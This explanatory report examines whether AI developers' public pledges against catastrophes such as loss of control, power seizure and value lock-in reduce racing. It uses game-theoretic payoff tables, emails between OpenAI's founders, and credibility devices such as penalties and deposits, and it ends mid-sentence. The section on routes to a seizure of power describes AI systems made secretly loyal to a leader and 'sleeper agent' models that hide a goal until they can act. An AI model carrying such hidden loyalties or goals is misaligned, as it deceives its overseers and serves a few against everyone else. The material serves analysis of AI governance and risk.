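# Public pledges by AI developers to rule out catastrophic risks, and their effect on trust and racing

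## Pledges, races and trust: the basic ideas

In this report, a pledge is a public promise by an AI developer about a named catastrophic risk, for example that it will not cause or permit a particular catastrophe. Such risks include the loss of human control over an AI system, the seizure of power by a small group, and value lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes permanent or nearly so. Pledges come mainly from frontier developers, whose systems are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Both the public and competitors hear these pledges, and competitors must decide how much time they can spend on safety while others press ahead. The question is whether competitors feel less pressure to race when one developer promises to rule out a catastrophe.

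Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how racing can escalate. Suppose that first place in a market is worth more than second. A company that cuts its safety testing gains speed, which improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut testing too. They all end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues assume, though they acknowledge research in which late entrants often do better.

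In their usage, companies cooperate when each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing to win. Trust is a company's confidence that others will reciprocate if it cooperates. A pledge is one way to create that confidence, and it is credible if others have reason to expect the developer to keep it even when breaking it would be advantageous.

### What a pledge contains

Some pledges rule out an outcome altogether. In its Charter, OpenAI promises not to help anyone use AI in ways that would damage humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Other pledges oblige a developer to stop or slow under stated conditions. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. A developer can also promise to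 follow a procedure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

An outcome pledge directly addresses what people fear, but outsiders may discover a breach only when it is too late to prevent the harm. They can check much sooner whether a developer is following a procedure, though it could follow every step and still race.

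Rivals need to know five things about any pledge before they can act on it. The Seoul commitments provide some of this information.

- Whom it binds. The Seoul text lists its sixteen signatories, and a developer outside the list has promised nothing.
- What it rules out. Each Seoul signatory sets its own risk thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".
- How others would notice a breach. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a system has crossed a threshold. They also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
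- What follows a breach. The Seoul text contains no penalty. President Trump called a later accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he and AI executives signed in September 2026, "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- How the developer can change it or leave it. Seoul signatories may alter their approach if they publish their reasons. The companies behind the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) meant theirs to last until regulation covered the same issues.

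Developers do change their pledges. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions, and promised to be open about when, how and why its principles change. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, described changes to companies' safety frameworks as "moving the goalposts". AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments* urges developers to distinguish their plans from binding commitments, since a rival that mistakes a plan for a promise will see an ordinary change of plan as a betrayal.

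### When a believed pledge changes a rival's choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides two simple models of the situation. In both, two developers each decide whether to restrain, which means keeping up safety work and losing some speed, or to race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the row developer's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

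In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, each developer likes mutual restraint best but fears restraining alone.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival restraining. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ ½. A developer that puts the chance at 40% expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it races. If a pledge raises its estimate to 60%, it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it restrains. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither developer gains by changing its strategy alone. Either both restrain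 or both race, depending on what each believes the other will do.

The prisoner's dilemma differs in one respect. Here the best result for a developer is to race while its rival restrains.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is now worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 1 more whatever the value of *p*. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint, so a perfectly believed pledge does not change its choice.

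In both games, a developer that intends to race has a motive to pledge restraint, because it does better if its rival holds back. It gets 3 instead of 2 in the assurance game and 4 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The rival therefore cannot rely on the pledge alone. If the rival does hold back, the developer does best by keeping its pledge in the assurance game but by breaking it in the prisoner's dilemma. A pledge can work in the prisoner's dilemma only with a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be greater than 1.

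In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about rivalry between states, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a public statement a relatively weak commitment device, because a party that breaks it loses only credibility and social standing. They distinguish commitment from verification, which means outside checks on whether a party is keeping its promise. Verification affects *p* but not the payoffs, so it can be enough in an assurance game.

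A believed pledge can also backfire. Suppose that if both developers race, they cause a disaster so bad that each would rather have restrained alone. This swaps the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, so restraining alone is now worth 2 and racing together is worth 1. Game theorists call this game chicken. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 2 + *p* and racing 1 + 3*p*, so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is below one half. The developer was holding back because it feared that both would race, and its rival's promise removes that fear. Askell and colleagues make an exception for games of this type when they recommend building trust.

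The number of rivals also matters. If restraint benefits a developer only when all four of its competitors show restraint too, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is about 41%. That is below the 50% that the assurance game requires, even though each competitor looks reliable on its own. AI Lab Watch recommends conditional commitments for such cases. A developer promises to take a burdensome step if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same, and it explains what would count as assurance.

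### Which game developers are in

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game. Such a race would risk war, loss of control and the collapse of the winner's own political system, so an informed state would prefer that nobody ran it. They add that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence in the other side a state needs. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, and these put the required probability at only one ninth. (Their table, read in the usual order, has the last two figures the wrong way round, which would make restraint the better choice against any rival.)

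Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence in the rival's restraint. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds the system. Restraint would become the better choice only if the chance of Chinese development fell below 10%, so the United States would need 90% confidence in Chinese restraint. In this set-up, the confidence required is one minus the danger that a racer sees in its own project. A racer that sees a 50% danger needs only 50% confidence, while one that sees a 2% danger needs 98%, which a public promise is unlikely to provide. Both cases are assurance games, but whether a pledge has any practical chance of working depends on how dangerous developers think their own work is.

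Other writers classify these situations differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is a classification, not a finding, but if it is roughly right, a pledge to adopt a safety practice is more likely to succeed than a pledge to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms whose behavior depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing (holding capabilities to a rate that safety work can match). In between, both are possible, and the firms' expectations of each other matter as they do in the assurance game.

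Repetition can turn one game into the other. Suppose that each round of the prisoner's dilemma above has a four-in-five chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average. A developer that restrains until its rival races, then races for good, expects a total payoff of 15 against a rival with the same policy and 9 against a constant racer. A constant racer expects 12 against the conditional restrainer and 10 against another constant racer. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains conditionally, conditional restraint yields 9 + 6*p* and constant racing yields 10 + 2*p*, so conditional restraint does better when *p* is above one quarter. If the chance of another round falls below one half, constant racing does better however much the developer trusts its rival. Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but that very rapid AI progress could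 make development more like a single round.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues put these considerations into one general rule. Call a developer's payoff *a* when both sides restrain, *b* when it restrains alone, *c* when it races alone and *d* when both race. Restraint pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five factors changes one term. In the assurance game, the rule gives a minimum probability of (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]. The table below shows how a half-point change in each payoff affects this minimum.

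| Factor | Term it moves | Change | Minimum *p* for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, belief that the rival will restrain | up | 0.50, as before |
| Shared upside | *a*, both restrain | 4 to 4.5 | 0.40 |
| Low exposure | *b*, restraining alone | 1 to 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | *c*, racing alone | 3 to 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Shared downside | *d*, both race | 2 to 1.5 | 0.33 |

High trust makes a developer more confident that others will cooperate, without changing how confident it needs to be before cooperating itself. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, lists public commitment to a high safety standard among the ways to build trust, along with openness about spending on safety and joint work on benchmarks. It also says that when one company stops trusting the others and stops cooperating, the next company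 has grounds to stop too, and that growing trust can spread in the same way.

Shared upside is the extra value of a world in which everyone takes care, such as fewer accidents and less misuse. OpenAI's example of low exposure is the European rules on hazardous substances. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a firm that kept using lead could do little harm to those that complied. Makers of USB connectors have a low advantage from departing from the standard, because their products would not fit most devices. Reducing this advantage can make taking care worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone cannot. If a regulator's fine cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, the game would become an assurance game with a minimum *p* of one half.

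Shared downside is the harm that careless development does to the whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies created and funded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This factor has less effect than it seems to if a catastrophe would also harm the developer that held back, because *b* then falls along with *d*. If they fall equally, the minimum *p* does not change.

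Different kinds of pledge affect different terms. A promise to stop or slow under stated conditions is meant to raise *p*, as is a promise of outside audits, which give rivals evidence about what the developer is doing. A promise never to seize power works mainly by raising *b*, because a rival that restrains itself and loses has less to fear from the winner. If the promise is worth half a point to the loser, the higher *b* lowers the minimum *p* from 0.50 to 0.33. The full effect is somewhat smaller because the rival might also lose when both race, so the promise raises *d* too. With even odds of losing in that case, *d* rises by a quarter of a point and the minimum *p* is about 0.43.

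In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise of this type between states. They suggest that the United States could make its adversaries less likely to take preventive action if it demonstrated that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. Such a promise concerns how a country would use its lead, so it could calm a rival without slowing development.

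## Promising not to lock in values or take control

A promise about how a developer would use its lead matters most if the lead could become permanent. No government has yet made its power permanent, because rulers die, officials reinterpret orders, and foreign states continue to offer an alternative. Value lock-in would mean removing all these sources of change, and advanced AI might make that possible.

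### How AI could make values permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would make lock-in technologically feasible. Whoever controlled it could build AI systems that preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely.

A written constitution may last for centuries, but each generation of judges reads it differently. An AI system is digital, so its owners can copy it exactly, store the copies in many places and compare a working system with the original. They could also ask the original how a rule applies to a case that nobody foresaw. If such systems also ran the police, the army and the economy, there would be no officials left to slowly change the rules or refuse to carry them out.

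Developers could use AI to lock in their values only if they could give a system exactly the values they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably, and if no outside power were strong enough to overturn the arrangement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if a group seized only one country, other countries could stop it from locking in its rule, though states might also sign permanent treaties not to interfere with each other. A group that seized the country with the most advanced AI might then dominate the rest, for instance by developing new weapons or by preventing anyone else from building powerful AI.

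### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues think that the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

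One way to take control is through an AI workforce that is loyal to its leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders. AI systems that replace them could obey a single person. Armed forces would probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could push them to deploy such weapons too soon, and a head of state could insist on systems that put his or her commands first. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

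Another danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group. If AI did most of a company's research, the chief executive could instruct it, without any employee knowing, to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Audits might find such a loyalty, but this would be difficult if the developer were technically far ahead of the auditors.

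The remaining route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves, citing security or productivity, and set millions of copies to work on weapons, hacking or political strategy, with no human workers to raise the alarm. They might not need much force, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene. Exclusive access also makes it easier to build secret loyalties into AI systems and hide them.

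The risk of a coup is greater if one project is far ahead of the others, though Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk even among several equally capable companies. Racing for a decisive lead therefore moves developers toward the position from which a coup is easiest. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many people would attempt one, but they list possible motives, including personal aggrandizement, ideology, and the belief that *not* seizing power would lead to a catastrophe. Even a conscientious developer could come to hold that belief.

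### Why this fear drives racing

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer restrains if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at one half or more. Now suppose it expects a winning rival to impose its own values, and counts that as a loss of two points. A developer that restrains while its rival races is sure to lose, so its payoff falls from 1 to −1. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, the payoff falls by one point, from 2 to 1. The developer now restrains only if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at two thirds or more.

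That calculation assumes that nobody imposes anything when both sides restrain. If the rival still has an even chance of winning when both work carefully, the payoff for mutual restraint falls from 4 to 3, the same as for racing alone. Restraint is then only as good as racing if the developer is certain that its rival will restrain, and worse in every other case. A promise to slow down does nothing about this fear, because it leaves open what the winner will do. A believed promise not to impose one's values removes the two-point loss and brings the threshold back to one half. (Models of AI races use the term enmity for how much a developer minds a rival's safe victory.)

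OpenAI's founders had this fear from the beginning. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and objected to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports.

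By September 2017 the founders had the same suspicion of each other. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a post responding to a lawsuit by Musk, includes emails from their negotiations over a for-profit company. Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly as the board grew. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they did not want a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

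Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They doubted that this would last, partly because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. Nine minutes after their email, Musk wrote that discussions were over. Although they had worked with him for almost two years, they judged him by what the proposed structure would allow and how he behaved in the negotiation, not by his assurance. Competitors, who know each other less well, have even less reason to rely on stated intentions.

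Fear of Google also shaped OpenAI's plans for growth. In January 2018 Musk warned that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Brockman replied with a plan for custom hardware, a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race", because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left soon after, and in 2023 he founded a competing AI company, xAI.

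OpenAI selected these emails to support its side of a legal dispute. They also show a financial motive alongside the fear of a dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions, and that they had neglected the question of control because they were satisfied with their own shares.

### Holding power without settling the future

Some researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, expect a few developers to gain enormous power and ask what they should do with it. They see no competent worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of AGI, so they argue that whoever builds it first will have to prevent a catastrophe. That group may have to take some drastic step to keep others from destroying the world with the same technology, but the researchers think it has no right to decide what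 the future should look like. If the Romans had been able to fix their morality for all time, the result would have been a tragedy, and a modern company or nation has no better claim to do so. The researchers say the group should only end the immediate danger, then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. It should make no lasting decisions before the danger has ended, because there will be no hurry afterward.

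If all developers held this view and knew that the others did, they would hardly care who won, and the fear behind the founders' emails would have no basis. The researchers see some hope of this because they think anyone able to align AGI must be unusually competent and clear-headed, and that most people would, on reflection, rather leave room for moral growth than make their present opinions permanent. These are guesses about character, and a brilliant engineer can still want to rule.

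The drastic step is a bigger problem because, to a rival, a group that temporarily disables everyone else's AI looks just like a group that is taking over. The group would also have to keep its promise to hand power back when nobody could enforce it. Davidson and colleagues list the belief that someone must act or the world will end as one motive for a coup. A developer that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to rule out such a step, or agree with them in advance on who could authorize it and who could end it.

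### What developers have put in writing

The power clause in OpenAI's Charter covers the company's own conduct as well as the uses it enables, because OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. The Charter does not define "unduly concentrate power", and it contains no promise about locking in anyone's values.

Another clause of OpenAI's Charter deals directly with racing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. This is a strong promise, but it does not cover the situation OpenAI's founders feared in 2017, because a project whose leader might become a dictator is not value-aligned. The Charter also names no outside judge of which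 projects qualify.

Altman returned to the subject in April 2026, promising to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and calling for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI laboratories alone. His main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he does not offer competition among many providers as an alternative to concentration. The omission matters because a company can sell AI to everyone and still keep its most capable systems for itself. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had objected to AI whose "benefits or control" belong to a few, and control is harder to share than benefits.

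The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI comes close to a rule against lock-in by an AI system when it warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Models must also support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down.

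These rules restrain the model more than the company. OpenAI writes the Spec, the only source of its models' highest-ranking instructions, and can change it. A model that always accepts correction from its developer will not impose its own mistakes on the world, but it offers little protection if the developer wants to misuse it.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, relies more on character and virtue and less on rules. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. This addresses the danger of an AI workforce that obeys its leaders in everything. However, a model that can refuse its developer may also refuse when its own judgment is wrong, and a leader bent on taking power could order the training of another version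 that does not refuse.

### What a precise pledge would say

A developer can promise that other people will be able to change the values it builds into its systems, but it cannot promise to keep values out of them. Any decision about which requests a model should refuse, or how it should discuss politics, expresses some view of what is good, and so does OpenAI's choice to promote human agency.

Preventing lock-in may itself require lasting rules. Davidson and colleagues propose, for example, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Such a rule works only if it binds future leaders who want to repeal it, so it also fixes part of the future. But it governs how people make decisions and leaves open what they decide. Not everyone will consider that neutral, because an open future could include torture. Someone who cares above all about ending suffering might prefer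 to abolish torture permanently, even if that means lock-in.

With these difficulties in mind, a developer could adapt the recommendations of Davidson and colleagues into a pledge of four clauses:

- We will not train any system to serve a person or group in secret, and this applies to our own executives and owners.
- No individual or small group will have sole use of our most capable systems. Several independent organizations will have access to the same capabilities.
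- We will not use our systems, or supply them to anyone else, to gain or keep political power unlawfully or by dismantling the checks on a government.
- We will not design a system to resist legitimate changes to its values, and we will publish who can order such changes.

The ban on secret loyalties is the clearest of these, though outsiders would struggle to check it. Shared access is easier to check, because the organizations that are supposed to have it can report whether they do. But sharing access also spreads dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, to more people, so the developer would have to choose its partners carefully.

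The word "unlawfully" is not enough in the clause on political power, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help would-be autocrats find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The word "legitimate" in the last clause has the same problem, since a government that is dismantling democracy may have formal authority to order changes. A developer could require the agreement of several bodies that no one person controls, such as a court and an independent regulator. Who else should have a say, including people in other countries, is a question of consent.

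None of the clauses prevents the developer's leaders from abandoning the pledge. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to seizing power. They put more hope in measures that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. They also argue that protections could prevent the opportunity for a coup from arising, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity.

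### The case for settling some things early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, criticizes the advice to leave the future open. It argues that some agreements benefit everyone involved only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, gives the example of insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract, but only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house.

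The paper applies the idea to the United States and China, but says companies could make similar deals. In its example, each side has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

Suppose both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they own, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In powers of ten, winning is worth 4 and losing 0. The gamble is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and the agreement gives each side fifty times that amount.

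An even split becomes harder to agree on as the outcome becomes clearer. Since 5,000 is about 10^3.7, a side prefers half of everything if four times its probability of winning is below 3.7, or equivalently if that probability is below about 92%. A side with a 90% chance of winning would accept an even split, but at 95% it would demand more than half. If it were certain of winning, it would have no selfish reason to share.

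The result depends heavily on this attitude to risk. A party that valued each unit equally would consider the gamble worth about 5,000 units and gain nothing from the agreement. A developer that wants its own values to govern as much of the future as possible might be closer to that case, and rivals have the most reason to fear such a developer.

Enforcement is the other weak point. A party confident that it can take everything has a strong reason to break the agreement, and neither sanctions nor a damaged reputation would matter much to it afterwards. A reader of the Forethought summary objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. The paper's suggestions include having both sides grow in step, so that neither could win by a single breach, and having AI systems enforce the terms, even against their own makers. It acknowledges that one side might build up the decisive technology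 in secret. Its conclusion on whether such an agreement could work is uncertain but "more hopeful than not".

Even an enforceable agreement could be unwise. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with share markets, quickly sold them for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who sign away a share of the future before they understand its value could make the same mistake. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* proposes several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. One is a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps 10%. Another is a clause that voids a deal if an agreed future AI model finds that it was badly conceived. For states, the paper suggests agreements that expire or come up for review,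 as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did after 30 years.

A developer that promised never to help make anything permanent would also rule out permanent power-sharing agreements, which could reduce its rivals' fear of losing. It could instead promise not to lock in the rule of any one party, while remaining free to join agreements that divide power among several. This exception would need limits, because such agreements can still exclude others. In the paper's example, the United States and China split all 10,000 units and other countries get nothing.

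## What makes a promise believable

Rivals must decide whether to believe a developer's pledge, however precisely the developer words it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such statements can still be informative. Suppose a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and a new employee would be miserable in the one that doesn't suit her ability. She will describe her ability truthfully, because a lie could put her in the wrong job. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

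Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a promise about future conduct. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if only a speaker who plans to keep it would want the listener to believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint fails both tests. In the assurance game it passes the first, because a developer whose rival restrains gets a payoff of 4 from restraint and 3 from racing.

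The promise fails the second test, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990. Even a developer that plans to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it would make the same promise as a sincere developer. In Aumann's version of the game, these payoffs are 8 and 7. He concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested the argument on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One student in each pair wrote down an intended choice, and then both chose whether to cooperate or play safe. Each earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. A student who cooperated alone got between 0 and 50, depending on the version of the game, while the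 partner got 80.

Senders promised to cooperate 95% of the time, and after such a promise both students cooperated in about 90% of cases. Without messages, both cooperated in only 13% to 21% of cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did. Messages also increased cooperation much less in the original game when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Charness describes, found a weaker effect even in a game of Aumann's type. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate.

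These students were playing for about $10 each, so the results are a poor guide to what a company would do for billions of dollars. The order of events probably matters for AI, though. A developer that pledges restraint while it is still making its plans resembles the senders whose promises worked, but one that has already ordered the chips for a larger training run resembles the others. Rivals often cannot tell which kind of developer they are dealing with.

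### Tying hands and sinking costs

A developer can make a promise more believable by giving up its ability to break the promise or its reason to do so. Similarly, a general who burns the bridge behind the army makes a threat to stand and fight more believable, because the army can no longer retreat. Patell and Guest quote the economist Thomas Schelling's paradox that power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

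Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can back their words with losses. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer a loss later only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by taking a loss immediately, whatever they do afterward, for example by mobilizing troops. An AI developer would tie its hands by giving its largest customers the right to cancel their contracts if it released a model above its own risk limit. It would sink a cost by holding back a finished model for three months and losing sales it could never recover.

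A sunk cost makes a promise believable only if a sincere developer would pay more than an insincere one. Suppose that in the assurance game both developers will race unless one makes a promise that the other believes. A sincere developer then gains 2 from being believed, because mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual racing 2. A developer that intends to race whatever happens gains only 1, because racing alone is worth 3. If a developer pays 1.5 to back its promise, its rival can conclude that it is sincere.

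The conclusion no longer holds if the payoff from racing alone is very high. If it were 5 instead of 3, the insincere developer would gain 3 from being believed and would give up more than the sincere one to achieve that. Patell and Guest reach the same result for states. A country that plans to dominate others with advanced AI has even more reason to avoid a preventive attack than a country that would leave them alone, so it will match any upfront sacrifice the restrained country makes.

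A penalty for breach avoids this problem, because a developer that keeps its promise never incurs it. If being the only developer to race is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4, a penalty of more than 1 that is sure to be imposed makes keeping the promise the better choice. An honest developer therefore has little to lose by agreeing to a large penalty, unless an outsider might wrongly accuse it or circumstances might change.

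### How large the penalty must be

A developer may hope to break a promise without anyone noticing, so the penalty usually has to exceed the gain to deter a breach. Suppose a breach would earn the developer $10 billion and others would detect it with probability 0.4. The developer expects to pay 0.4 times the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.4, or $25 billion. If the probability of detection is 0.8, the penalty must exceed $12.5 billion. Better checks on compliance can therefore replace heavier penalties.

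This assumes that the developer keeps the $10 billion even when others catch it breaking its promise. If they could take the gain away, the developer would profit only when it escaped detection. The penalty would then have to exceed $15 billion at the lower probability of detection and only $2.5 billion at the higher one. But a technical lead is hard to take away once the developer has used it to attract customers or build the next model.

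A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $20 billion faced a penalty of $25 billion with probability 0.4, it would expect to lose only $8 billion, and the breach would still be profitable. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the "power shift problem". A sum that is very large today might seem trivial to a country that had gained enormous wealth and military power from AI. They write about the United States and its adversaries, but a company that expected to dominate its market or a government would make a similar calculation.

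A developer's intentions can also change after it makes a promise, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New people may take over, or the same people may begin to want different things as overwhelming power comes within reach. A signal that reveals what today's leaders want is then of limited use, while a penalty still applies to their successors. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since any one is likely to be inadequate. For example, the threat of losing a $5 billion deposit and $8 billion of business would deter the breach if the probability of detection were 0.8, but not if it were 0.4.

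### Reputation, charters, deposits and contracts

Reputation is the simplest commitment device. Even if no court enforces a promise, a developer that breaks it may lose researchers who joined because of its promises and customers who chose it for its caution. Staff are also well placed to notice a breach, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some of those who report one. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from disclosing information to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against them for disclosing it.

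Reputation may not hold a developer to its promise, because the people who are supposed to punish a breach may benefit from it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain. Employees who own shares and customers who want the most capable model might be just as forgiving. A developer can also replace the staff who leave.

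A company can go further than a public pledge by writing the pledge into its legal charter, or by letting a nonprofit or trust appoint directors who will uphold it. (OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles, not a legal charter.) But the board and shareholders can usually amend a legal charter together, and the trustees can decide not to act.

A more drastic design would automatically destroy a developer's models or chips after a breach, but the developer's creditors and the government would have strong reasons to intervene. The developer could instead give most of its shares to an outside guardian, with no voting rights until a breach occurred. The guardian could then take control and stop the company from racing. However, the guardian would also make a fortune if the company raced successfully, and could agree to overlook the breach. The developer would also have to define a breach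 clearly enough to avoid handing over control by accident.

With a forfeitable deposit, the developer hands money or equipment to an independent party and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising costly signals for states, because they do not depend on anyone's disapproval, but see three difficulties:

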